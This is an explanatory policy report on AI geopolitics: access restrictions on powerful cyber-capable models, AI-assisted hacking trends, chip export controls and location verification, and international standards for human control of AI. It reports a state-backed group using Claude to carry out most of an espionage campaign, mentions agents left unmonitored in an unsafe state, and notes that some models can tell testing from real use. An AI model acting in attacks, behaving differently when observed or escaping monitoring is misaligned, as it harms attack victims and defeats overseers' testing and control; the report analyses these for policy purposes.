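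The order cannot have caused most of these projects. The EU had launched its own plan for technological sovereignty before 12 June. In late June it also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Allies seem to be hedging. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere summed up their position as "We'll build around what we can't", though Cohere would profit if allies did this.

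Chinese officials privately feared that Mythos could become an offensive weapon, according to Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*. They also considered a similar restriction. On 7 July Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Nusca (2026), in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*, adds that the talks covered open models as well as closed ones. The consultancy Trivium China (2026), in *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models*, thinks that Beijing had seen Washington control the release of Mythos and wanted the same ability.

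If China restricted foreign access to its AI models, it would give up an advantage that the US restriction had created. The opinion column *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* (Lo, 2026) argues that cutting foreigners off from US models draws their attention to China's open ones. China benefits from that attention only while it keeps publishing them. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* points out that curbs would undermine Beijing's offer of cheap AI to poorer countries and raise costs for American businesses that use Chinese models.

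### Evidence that people misuse AI for attacks

The Amazon researchers harmed nobody, but other people have used AI in real attacks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude also made mistakes, such as presenting public information as a stolen secret. Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders have been able to check little of its account.

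Anthropic did not offer Claude in China at the time, but the group gained access anyway, so a rule against foreign users might not have stopped it.

Attacks of this kind became much more common in autumn 2026. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At that rate, a full month would bring about 1,600 reports, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but it isn't possible to tell how many from the count alone. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around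 the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

The British agency found that attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access. It considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. Installing updates on time probably protects an organisation from these attacks more than limiting access to the most powerful American model would.

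The finding may not hold for stronger models. Good practice includes patching known flaws, but nobody can patch a flaw that only the attacker knows about. A model that finds many unknown flaws could therefore help attackers breach even organisations that follow good practice, which is the case for limiting access to it.

### How long the lead has to last

Holding a model back works only until attackers can get an equally good one elsewhere. Let L be the lead, the number of months before a freely available model has the same ability. Let R be the number of months that defenders need to find the flaws, write the repairs and install them. If defenders have the model from the first day and attackers don't, then

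months of exposure = R − L, or zero if L is at least as long as R.

If repairs take five months, defenders with an eight-month lead finish three months before attackers have a comparable model. With a three-month lead, some systems remain unrepaired for up to two months after attackers have one.

A full block, by contrast, makes the defenders wait as well. They can start only when the free model comes out, which is also when the attackers get it.

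| | Lead of 8 months | Lead of 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders | No exposure | 2 months of exposure, from month 3 |
| Full block | 5 months of exposure, from month 8 | 5 months of exposure, from month 3 |
| Open release | 5 months of exposure, from the first day | 5 months of exposure, from the first day |

A full block on access delays the period of danger but does not shorten it, unless defenders use the delay to strengthen their systems in other ways. Giving defenders early access helps even when their head start is too short to prevent all exposure, because it cuts the exposure from five months to two.

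Repair times vary a lot, which the figure for repairs doesn't show. A software company might write a repair in a week, while a small hospital takes nine months to install it because it can't take its machines offline. The hospital would remain exposed under either lead. If officials want a short lead to be enough, helping the slowest organisations install repairs may do more good than delaying the model by another month.

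The lead also varies by ability. If Anthropic's tests are right, it was zero for the flaws in the Amazon report. It was longer for the strongest abilities of Mythos 5, but nobody could know in advance how long. Intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) wrote in a June statement that "the timeline is not years, it is months", as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell security services, but the rise in attacks that autumn supports their warning.

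### Four ways to handle a powerful model

A *full block* prevents anyone from misusing the model through its developer's service, but attackers can still use other models. It makes most sense as a short emergency measure while engineers find out how serious a bypass is. Of the options, it fragments the technology the most, particularly when a government imposes it by nationality and without warning. Like the threat of a shutdown order, it gives customers abroad a reason to switch to models they can run themselves.

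By the arithmetic above, giving defenders early access does the most to reduce misuse, but somebody has to choose the defenders. Each new partner can repair more software but could also leak access. Suppose each partner has a 0.1% chance of leaking access during the defenders' lead. With 50 partners, the chance of at least one leak is about 5%, and with 200 it is about 18%. The developer can reduce this risk by monitoring how partners use the model and closing accounts with unusual activity.

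Giving only one country's defenders early access to these models divides countries. Project Glasswing was at first open only to American participants, which frustrated foreign diplomats before June. Anthropic later gave 200 institutions in 15 countries access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and planned to add another 150, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Choosing partners by the software they maintain would be safer than choosing them by nationality. For example, if a company in Munich writes the software that runs pumps in Ohio, giving its engineers the model makes Ohio safer.

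A developer can require users to prove their identity before they get access to the model's strongest cybersecurity functions. This would make it harder to resell access, which the British agency identified as one of the attackers' main sources, and harder for banned users to return. But if a million people applied, including 100 criminals, a check that stopped 90% of the criminals and wrongly rejected 1% of everyone else would admit 10 criminals and shut out about 10,000 honest people. The developer would still have to monitor the people it accepted.

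Nationality is a poor test for access, because it would let in an American criminal while excluding a Danish security engineer. Checks that apply the same standard in every country need not divide the market much, but they would exclude people without accepted documents, and some users will not want to hand over their passports.

*Open release.* Publishing a model's weights gives every defender access, including those that no government would put on an access list. It fragments access the least, because users abroad don't need the developer's permission. But it also gives attackers the model on the same day, and the developer cannot recall it if the release proves to be a mistake. Open release is therefore easiest to justify when the lead is already close to zero.

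Developers can combine these options. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone with its strongest cybersecurity functions blocked, and Mythos 5 to selected defenders. OpenAI chose a similar arrangement in September for its Astra model, which had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. This seems the best available arrangement as long as the safeguards on the public version hold and foreign defenders can join the trusted group.

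### The dispute over cryptography

Some weaknesses take far longer than five months to repair. Cryptography protects bank transfers and private messages with mathematical problems that outsiders cannot solve in a reasonable time. Researchers test these methods by trying to break them, and AI has become good at this. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two results obtained with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a new digital signature scheme. The other improves the known attacks on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affects any system in use.

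By December Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses and reported them privately to the government. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and spies on foreign ones, then urged agencies and businesses to upgrade their encryption immediately. Government cybersecurity agencies jointly said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026).

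On 3 December the New York Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to confine any later work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied this. The NSA has since pushed back on the reports and says it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

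The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), issued on 5 December, said the companies had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. It did not announce a pause.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT, argues against slowing the research. In her essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she favours careful disclosure but warns that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She points out that testing cryptography makes it stronger. She has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption technology, but her argument does not depend on it.

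The timelines mostly support her argument. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first standards for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers in 2024, and governments have set deadlines for adopting it that run to 2035. If the switch takes nine more years, a lead of eight months covers less than a tenth of that time. A pause could still help if it gave banks and governments time to move their most sensitive data to the new encryption first and no rival made the same discoveries in the meantime.

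Unlike withholding a model from attackers, a pause would also make a flawed replacement for today's encryption more likely to end up in millions of devices, because researchers would stop looking for flaws. Engineers are still choosing the replacements, and AI found the weakness in HAWK before anyone relied on it. For this reason, the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought in July that there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at testing encryption.

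Keeping the details of a weakness secret for a while is easier to justify than stopping the research, because it gives the people who maintain the affected systems time to upgrade them. An agency that learns the details and also spies on foreign communications has a reason to keep some weaknesses to itself, and foreign governments know this. If the NSA supervised the only team allowed to look for weaknesses, other countries might trust American encryption standards less and write their own, as China already does. A bank that operates in both markets would then have to maintain two sets of encryption and repair the flaws in each.

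## Disputes over which country controls the technology, from bank computers to Nvidia chips

Some countries want technology that their own state controls, as when a country writes its own encryption standard because it distrusts American ones. In 2014, China told its banks to buy computer equipment that was "secure and controllable" in this sense. As of December 2026, the US Congress is close to requiring a way to locate the advanced AI chips that American companies export. In both cases, one government gains control over equipment at another's expense.

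### The bank rules of 2014

On 3 September 2014 the China Banking Regulatory Commission, then the country's bank regulator, and three other departments issued an opinion on secure and controllable technology in banking. Detailed guidelines followed on 26 December. According to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, they aimed to improve banks' information security and, more broadly, China's financial security.

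Each bank had to raise the share of such products among its computer equipment by at least 15% a year, to at least 75% by 2019, according to Mondaq's *China banking IT regulation tightened up*. The 15% presumably means percentage points, since a bank starting from zero in 2015 would then reach exactly 75% in five years.

For certain products, Chinese citizens or institutions had to own or control the intellectual property, the supplier had to file its source code with the regulator, and the risks in its supply chain had to be controllable, which could favour local vendors.

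Only part of the dispute over control concerns what a computer does. An official can read the source code to look for a hidden function that sends customers' data abroad, but must also check that the bank is running the same code. The owner's nationality is much weaker evidence of how the system behaves. An ownership test would reject a well-built German payment system but could accept a badly written Chinese one.

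China had grounds for suspicion. The Snowden leaks had described American surveillance through technology companies, and further documents published in May 2014 showed US intelligence staff intercepting exported network equipment to install spying tools.

Foreign companies saw the rules mainly as a trade barrier. Schaub (2015), a lawyer in China, described "a panic" among financial institutions and technology vendors. Regulation Tomorrow's *PRC banking regulators impose tougher IT security rules on Chinese banks* (2015) noted that the detailed procurement rules were not public. The German industry association Bitkom joined a European protest, and its *Joint EU Industry Letter China Banking Regulation* warned that the requirement would exclude almost all foreign companies from the market. SIFMA, which represents American securities firms, and other associations objected that banks usually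 have no right to disclose a supplier's code and that suppliers could sue them for doing so.

In April 2015 the regulator told banks to suspend the guidelines while it revised them.

### What survived in later law

The phrase reappeared within three months in Article 25 of China's National Security Law, passed on 1 July 2015. The article makes it a national goal for core network technology, key infrastructure, and the information systems and data of important sectors to be *anquan kekong*. It sets no quota and does not define the term.

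Later rules rely more on reviewing particular purchases. Under the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, operators of critical infrastructure must submit purchases that may affect national security to a government review. Under the 2020 review measures, officials must consider whether outsiders could illegally control or disrupt the equipment, and whether politics, diplomacy or trade could interrupt its supply. A foreign supplier can reduce the risk of outside control or disruption by letting inspectors examine its product, but it can do little about the risk to supply because its own government decides on export controls.

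In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced that products from the American memory chip maker Micron had failed such a review. It told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them, but published no technical details. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that a confidential Chinese order from 2022, known as Document 79, had again set a deadline, telling state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027. China thus continued the policy behind the rules that foreign protests had stopped.

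### How an exported chip could show where it is

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a buyer in a permitted country can resell them there. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to make such smuggling easier to detect. An amendment text published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required the Commerce Department to ensure, within a year, that covered chips had a location-verification mechanism before they were exported. It would also have required companies with export licences to notify the department of problems such as diversion.

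The bill as drafted allows facility inspections, signed statements from companies, or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Signed statements cost the least, but a front company set up by smugglers would also sign one.

The signal method depends on the speed of light. A server whose location is known sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so

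greatest possible distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's answer in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 km away and may well be in Kuala Lumpur. An answer from a chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay the answer but can't speed it up. To deceive the server, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and leave a copy in Malaysia.

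Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in a bank or a military laboratory across town. The signal also does not show what the chip is computing or for whom.

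### The H20 and the accusation of a back door

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, designed the H20 as a weaker chip that it could legally sell in China. The US government blocked those sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors (hidden ways into a chip). It demanded documents, as CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports, and claimed to have information about remote shutdown and tracking functions. It published no technical proof with the summons but pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Buyers were therefore already becoming suspicious of existing chips because of a tracking bill that Congress had not passed.

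Nvidia answered that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". In the company's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, security chief David Reber argued that such features could let somebody disable hardware without the user's knowledge or consent. He called them single points of failure, according to Heise's *Nvidia's response to China*, and compared them with the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device that gave the government a way to read messages. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found in 1994 that users could defeat that access, and the project failed.

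Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, since it was trying to keep its Chinese customers and prevent a new legal requirement in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* notes that the company published its reply in English and Chinese and urged American policymakers to drop the proposals for both tracking and remote disabling. These functions are separate, since a chip can report its location without allowing anyone to shut it down remotely.

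### One chip, three parties

Suppose a bank in Guangzhou legally buys an American AI chip to detect fraudulent payments. The manufacturer could sell the chip in three versions. The plain version has no remote function. The located version responds to signals that check its location. The licensed version also stops working unless an American server renews its permission every 24 hours.

| | Plain | Located | Licensed |
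|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Relies on paperwork and inspections | Knows roughly where the chip is | Can stop it within 24 hours |
| Beijing and the bank | Decide whether it runs | Still decide, but must let it answer a foreign server | Can run it only while Washington agrees |
| An attacker | Has to break into the bank | May find a flaw in the software that answers | Can stop every such chip by taking over or disabling the licence server |

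Someone can control the chip in all three versions. Of the three, the licensed version is the one over which Washington has the most control and Beijing the least, for the same reason.

Longer licence periods also make the chips more reliable but weaken US control over them. If an attack takes the licence server offline for 30 hours, every chip with a 24-hour licence stops, including any used by a hospital in an allied country. With seven-day licences that expire at evenly spread times, about 18% stop (30 of 168 hours), but the US government might have to wait a week for a smuggled chip to shut down.

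The location checks in the Chip Security Act would take much less control from a bank that uses the chips than broader controls would. The Center for AI Safety, an American organisation that supports the bill, argues that signal-based checks protect privacy and need not enable government surveillance. It also expects them to allow more exports, since officials who can detect smuggling have less reason to ban sales to a whole country. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues against the bill on the grounds that the added functions could compromise the systems that the chips power, including those of American allies.

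That weakness is more serious if the software can change how the chip runs than if it only signs a random number, which gives an attacker little to exploit. The bank in Guangzhou also cannot be sure that a chip that now only reports its location will not later need a license to run. Nvidia's chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and Congress could require the company to add a stop function in an update.

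The worry has some basis. Newsroom America reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, plans to introduce a stricter bill next year. Much like the licensed version, it would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, which would be verified before they could connect.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, senators prepared to attach the act and two related bills to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains, Chow reported on the day Xi spoke in Shanghai (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat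 to global supply chains*, 2026).

The bills gained support in November, after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with an executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. On 3 December the head of an advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Later that day Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to add all three to the defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, but by 5 December its leaders had not released the final text.

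*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the package of bills. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring, so a company might be able to comply without any signal from the chip. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those from the Netherlands and Japan, and give those governments 150 days to align their rules.

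Nvidia has changed its position on chip tracking. When the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March, the company did not publicly disagree. Foster says its staff had told him privately that they could meet them. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software, whose records are used in US government audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays. It already monitors more than 100,000 chips. Outsiders can inspect the software's code, which makes it less suspicious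 than a hidden function, but they cannot learn from it what is in the chip's firmware.

In November the Commerce Department issued rules on remote access, because a chip that stays in Malaysia can still serve a customer in Shanghai over the internet. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. An American supplier told Martin that honest Malaysian customers who had already passed background checks faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

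### Where sales to China stand

Chinese companies need permission from both Washington and Beijing to buy Nvidia's H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. Washington agreed to allow sales in December 2025. In July 2026 Chinese officials told companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance that they could buy a limited number, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to apply and say how many chips it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000. Officials wanted to meet demand while protecting Chinese chipmakers and addressing cybersecurity concerns.

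A US Commerce Department official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China, Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. In August, ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under case-by-case import licences, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. An H200 in a foreign data centre gives ByteDance computing power without making a mainland data centre depend on American equipment. The new remote access rules may end this access.

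Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in its third quarter, or about 80,000 chips if each cost $30,000. By mid-November the company had stopped shipping them and no longer included such sales in its forecast, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

American export controls can slow Chinese AI and speed up Chinese chipmaking at the same time, though people who debate the controls often treat these as alternatives. Suppose that without controls China would import a million chips a year and make 100,000 of its own, measured by computing power. With controls, it imports 200,000 and makes 400,000, because its companies have to buy at home. China then has 600,000 chips instead of 1.1 million, but its domestic industry is four times as large. In this example,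 the controls slow Chinese AI this year but may weaken American influence five years later.

There is fairly good evidence for the slowing. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Beijing has strong reasons to favour Chinese chips, but in July 2026 it allowed H200 purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", a phrase quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). It would not have needed to do so if Chinese chips had been good and plentiful enough.

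DeepSeek is also the usual example for the opposing argument, that clever engineering can overcome a chip shortage. It reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips at a computing cost of about $5.6 million, a figure that excluded earlier research and experiments. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023. V3 therefore shows how much a good team can do with limited American hardware, but it provides little evidence about whether such a team could manage without any.

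China is replacing foreign chips with domestic ones. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes how procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance steer state-linked data centres away from Nvidia and guarantee some demand for chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies, though imported chips still dominate the high end. The export controls probably sped up this policy, because they left fewer alternatives for Chinese companies that might have ignored official advice to buy Huawei's chips. The policy itself is older, since the bank rules came eight years before the controls.

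Smuggling makes the effect of the export controls harder to measure. Huang acknowledged to senators on 3 December that people smuggle computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but nobody has a reliable count of those chips. If there are many, the controls have slowed Chinese AI less than one would estimate from official sales figures.

### What fragmentation costs

In *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), the consultancy BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated the cost of complete technological fragmentation, with each major region making all the chips it used in 2019. They estimated that this would require at least $1 trillion in extra initial investment and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%. The scenario is extreme, since no government is trying to make every kind of chip. The industry that paid for the study also benefits from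 open trade.

In *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (2021), Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund simulated barriers to trade in high-technology goods between blocs. They counted losses from reduced trade, from workers and capital moving to less productive uses, and from slower spread of knowledge across borders. The simulated losses came to around 5% of GDP in many countries.

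In *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (2022), Góes and Bekkers of the World Trade Organization modeled a world split into an eastern and a western bloc, with very expensive trade between them. They assumed that companies learn partly from the foreign components they use. The projected losses by 2040 reached 12% in some regions and were largest in poorer ones, which had the most to learn from imports. The result depends heavily on how quickly companies learn from imported parts, which is hard to observe.

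All three are simulations of splits much deeper than today's. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani, Han and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measures the effects of actual export controls. It compares the share prices of American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under the controls with the prices expected without them. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, though share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors may have overreacted. The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the researchers found no sign that they replaced those customers with others at home or in friendly countries.

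None of these figures is an estimate for AI, and none includes what a country gains if a rival has fewer means of attack. They show that a complete split would be very expensive, but they are not enough to judge whether an 18-month ban on one generation of chips is worth its cost.

### Hardware can be fenced off, but models leak

In *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026), the economist Alicia García-Herrero expects AI hardware to divide into blocs while models' abilities continue to spread between them. She argues that a single government can control some parts of AI but not others. Advanced chips, the machines that make them and high-speed memory come from a few companies, so officials can count them and stop them at a border. Models spread much more easily, through open weights and through distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers and leaves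 very little trace.

If she is right, governments pay for separate supply chains and get only part of the protection they wanted. Even with a ban on Blackwell chips and a Chinese rule against American chips, a Chinese company can still learn from an American model's answers, and an American start-up can still build on a Chinese model.

The distinction is one of degree, however. Rivals can get access to chips through smuggling and rented data centres, and a leaked model still needs chips to run. A hacker with a copied model and ten chips might run a few dozen agents at once, but to run 50,000 he would need a data centre, whose hardware governments can restrict. Chip controls therefore do more to limit the scale at which a rival can use an ability than to stop the rival from having it.

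### Reasons for distrust on both sides

China has good reason to want technology that no rival can switch off. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker that had broken the terms of a sanctions settlement. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks and resumed them only after agreeing to pay a $1 billion fine. Whatever ZTE had done, other Chinese companies learned that a decision in Washington could shut them down. Customers in allied countries learned a similar lesson from Washington's order against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

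This justifies keeping a second supplier, inspecting code and refusing chips that need a foreign licence to run, but not treating Chinese ownership as proof of security. Domestic chips can also have flaws, and a bank allowed to buy only from Huawei depends on a single supplier, as it did when it could buy only from Nvidia.

The American case is also sound in principle. Supporters of the Chip Security Act want to stop chip smuggling and to deny "our adversaries access to compute power", as Representative John Moolenaar said in a statement on Capitol Releases. A state need not sell a rival chips that could be used to train models that find unknown flaws in the seller's power grid, or to run thousands of attacking agents at once.

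Chip controls are poorly targeted for this purpose. The Chinese state-backed group that Anthropic caught in 2025 used Claude, an American model, so a ban on chip exports would not have stopped it. Most of the chips that a ban keeps out of China would have been used to recommend videos, detect fraud or answer customers. The case for controls is strongest for very large numbers of the newest chips and weakest for a single chip in a bank. There, a location check accurate to 20 miles would not reveal misuse, and a remote switch would give Beijing good reason to buy elsewhere.

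## International definitions and agreements on human control

Even governments that disagree about who should control chips say that people should be able to control AI. By December 2026 they had produced a technical definition of controllability, a treaty for a new AI organisation in Shanghai and several joint declarations. None of the declarations sets a time limit for stopping an AI system.

### A technical definition of controllability

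The most detailed definition comes from ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), usually cited as TS 8200. ISO and IEC are worldwide organisations of national standards bodies, and American, Chinese and European bodies take part in the committee that wrote the document. TS 8200 is voluntary, but the Canadian standards organisation CSA has adopted it as a national document.

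ISO/IEC define controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. A system is controllable if it shows its state to the controller well enough for the controller to control it, and if it accepts and carries out instructions that move it into another state.

A delivery robot might have four states: waiting, driving, unloading and stopped. ISO and IEC recommend that each state last long enough for someone to test it, that qualified people be able to observe it (through logs, for instance), and that defined operations lead into it. If the robot reports "waiting" while it is pushing against a pedestrian's leg, it fails the first condition, and an operator with a working stop button sees no reason to press it.

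The states of an AI agent are much harder to define. A log entry that reads "running code" would be accurate whether the agent was fixing a spreadsheet or breaking into a server. A developer would need more specific states, such as "contacting a computer outside the task", and a reliable way to detect them.

ISO/IEC call a system "out of control" only if it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions. By this definition, OpenAI's agents were not out of control in July, because OpenAI could still switch them off. They were in an unsafe state, though, and nobody was monitoring them. ISO/IEC also count uncertain states as unsafe, which is sensible because it requires operators who don't know what a system is doing to treat it as dangerous.

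Under this definition, the controller can be an authorised human "or another external agent", so a program that halts an AI agent without human approval counts as a controller. Such a program may be the only controller fast enough for some systems. But a company could meet the definition with an automatic monitor that no person supervises, which falls short of the human control that Xi asked for in Shanghai.

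### A handover at 30 metres a second

In a transfer of control, one controller releases the controls and another takes them over. In a car, the controls are the steering, accelerator and brakes.

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) while its driver reads. The car detects roadworks it can't handle and sounds an alarm. The driver needs 2 seconds to look up, 3 to understand the road ahead, and 2 to take the wheel and confirm that she has it.

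distance covered = 30 m/s × 7 s = 210 m

After that she still has to stop. If she brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car travels another 75 metres, so it has to detect the roadworks at least 285 metres away. The car can shorten this distance by driving more slowly, or by braking gently (here at 2 metres per second squared) while it waits for her.

| | Distance during the handover | Braking distance afterwards | Total |
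|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 30 m/s | 210 m | 75 m | 285 m |
| Constant 20 m/s | 140 m | 33 m | 173 m |
| 30 m/s, with gentle braking from the alarm | 161 m | 21 m | 182 m |

Gentle braking saves 103 metres even though the driver is no faster, but a lorry close behind may have to brake too. ISO/IEC include such external effects in the cost of control, along with the time, space, energy and material used.

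It also has to be clear who is in control during the seven seconds. If the car gives up control when the alarm sounds, nobody is steering, and if it waits only until the driver touches the wheel, she may be steering before she understands the road. ISO/IEC note that taking over can include a confirmation, and the safest design is for the car to keep control until the driver confirms. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, works roughly like this. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds after the request before it starts bringing itself to a stop.

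Taking over from an AI agent raises a similar problem. Suppose an engineer halts an agent that has moved 40 of 100 customer accounts to a new database. Halting it takes a second, but finding out which accounts it has moved and whether it left one half-moved may take an hour. The developer can make this easier by using what ISO/IEC call atomic operations, which a system performs either completely or not at all. Every account is then in one database or the other, and the engineer only has to read a list of which accounts have moved.

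### How to test a handover

ISO/IEC separate verification from validation. In engineering, verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it works for its intended use. For the car, verification includes a functional test of whether the brakes respond to the driver after she takes over, and a non-functional test of how long the handover takes. Validation has to involve ordinary drivers, including tired ones, because a car could pass every verification test with alert test drivers and still fail when its owner has been reading for an hour.

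The number of trials matters as well. If a handover works in all of n independent trials, a tester can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below

3 ÷ n.

After 1,000 handover trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If a million cars each made one handover a week, that would mean up to 3,000 failures a week. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, which is hardly practical on a test track. Manufacturers would have to add simulations and records from cars already on the road. ISO/IEC provide for such later evidence as retrospective validation.

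Even 300,000 trials may give misleading results for AI agents, because the formula assumes that a system behaves the same way in testing as in use, and some models can distinguish the two.

### Override, repair or decommission

Standards bodies wrote TS 8200, but governments have also accepted the principle, in the OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*. Principle 1.4 calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people safely override, repair or decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, added this wording to its AI principles in 2024. The United States and the European Union adhere to the principles, but China does not. In 2019 China endorsed the G20's AI principles, which were drawn from an earlier OECD version without this wording.

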